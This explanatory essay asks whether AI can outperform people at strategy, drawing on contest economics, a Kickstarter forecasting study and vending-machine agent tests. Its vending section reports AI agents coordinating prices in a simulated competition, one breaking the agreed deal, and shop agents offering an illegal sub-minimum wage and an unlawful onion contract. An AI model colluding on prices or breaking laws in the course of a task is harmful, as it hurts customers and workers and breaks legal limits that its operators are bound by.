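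The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs much more data than people do, and that could change. The project adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a learner that needed less data might discover a great deal about society from them.

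Barak and Edelman describe another difficulty with learning by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of ruining it, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that gets feedback only at the end of the longer plan would almost never see a success to learn from. People couldn't learn that way either, so they divide long projects into parts and check each one, and AI systems can do the same.

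### Beating people and achieving more than they did

Grace says contests probably leave a lot of room above human performance, because extra skill stays useful as long as opponents keep taking back what one has won. But if the prize is fixed, an AI system can beat people and still win no more than people used to.

Suppose two companies divide £10 million of sales in proportion to the quality of their advertising:

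company's sales = £10 million × own quality / (own quality + rival's quality)

Suppose two companies split £10 million of sales in proportion to how good their advertising is. If their advertising is equally good, each sells £5 million. If one company buys an AI system that makes its advertising nine times as good, its sales rise to £9 million. Even perfect advertising could at most double its original sales, to £10 million. If the rival then buys the same system, both return to £5 million, minus the cost of the system.

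In one of Grace's examples, superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers, and everything is as it was before. A human lawyer would lose badly to either of them. So AI could have a lot of room to beat human lawyers, even though trials can't produce more wins in total, since every win is a loss for someone else.

Critics of Grace's essay add that competition keeps making the goal harder. At first, a political campaign might need only an AI system that is good at placing advertisements. Once its opponent has one too, the campaign has to beat a powerful AI system instead of a human team. Each side therefore has a reason to use any remaining room above human performance, even if neither gains from it in the end. Grace imagines a few rounds of attack and defence, then a new balance once everyone knows the possible moves. How long that takes depends on how many good moves are left to discover.

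A fixed prize can still be extremely valuable. Suppose two parties are equally popular and chance typically moves a party's share of the vote by 3 percentage points. If AI wins one party 2 extra points, its chance of victory rises from 50% to 75%. With 6 extra points, it rises to about 98%. There are no more seats to win than before, but the winner makes the laws. (It isn't clear that AI could win those points, because most of its effect on people's opinions in experiments wore off within a year.)

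Someone who fears AI will take power should therefore ask whether it can beat people, while someone who hopes it will make a country richer should ask whether it can increase total wealth. A company can beat a rival by taking its customers, but it can also increase total wealth by inventing something people are glad to buy.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested one part of business strategy, choosing which ventures to back. They used 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter in late 2025. All had launched after the tested AI models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every prediction before the outcomes were known.

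Each forecaster saw summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and how much they had raised so far. The AI models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Each of 346 managers made three of the same comparisons, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet.

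| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

A random ranking would have a correlation of about 0, and a perfect one would have a correlation of 1. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. (Elsewhere in the paper, the best investor's accuracy on pairs is about 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

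The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The model was also the best of about 20, and the top scorer in such a small test has probably been a little lucky. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, with somewhat lower correlations.

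The managers ranked most projects badly but were nearly as good as the leading models at picking the ones that raised the most money. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top-five total, so a forecaster who left it out lost a large part of the possible score. This may explain why every forecaster scored either above 83% or no more than about 50%. The scores in the last column may therefore depend largely on whether a forecaster picked that project.

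Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than that of Gemini's ranking alone. People using AI may therefore do worse than the AI alone if they don't know when to follow it.

The results suggest that it is possible to judge short proposals better than these investors did, but choosing between proposals is only a small part of strategy. The forecasters didn't have to invent a product, hire anyone or respond to a rival, and the outcomes were known within weeks. This is closer to what Barak and Edelman define as a short-term task, the kind they expect AI to do well. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their test may make little use of abilities that sceptics consider distinctively human, such as forming a new theory of what a market will want. A real investor could also question the founders, which might help a person more than an AI system.

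### Vending machines run by AI

AI has done much worse in tests where it has to carry out its own plans. Vending-Bench 2, created by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. The agent chooses stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries may arrive late and customers may demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

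Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. The $63,000 is an estimate, not a measured human score or a ceiling. If it is roughly right, a better strategy, possibly a human one, could earn several times as much as these models do.

In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimate, though competition probably reduces how much each machine can earn.

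If the models had kept to their agreed minimum price, all three might have made more money, at their customers' expense. A higher balance therefore doesn't always mean a business has created more value. Such an agreement between competitors would also be illegal in the United States, so a real business may not be allowed to aim for the best result in the simulation.

AI agents have also run real machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and physical work such as restocking.

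Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop at a loss, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

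Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Adding an AI "chief executive" to supervise the agent helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

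The supervisor ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. This weakens the argument from copying, because a thousand copies of a manager who is too generous will all give money away, whereas a human organisation can appoint someone more suspicious to check the accounts.

The agents still needed a lot of help from people, who stocked the shelves and rescued them from bad decisions. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. They also offered a security guard $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law, but most would have known not to offer so low a wage.

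These shops are far from open-ended strategy. They are small, many customers tried to trick the agent for fun, and Anthropic gives no results from a person running the same shop. But a fair comparison is possible. If similar machines' monthly profits typically differ by £200 and AI earns £50 a month more per machine than people do, a one-month trial with about 250 machines run by AI and 250 run by people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody could run a similar experiment on governments, because there are only about 200 countries and no two are in the same situation.
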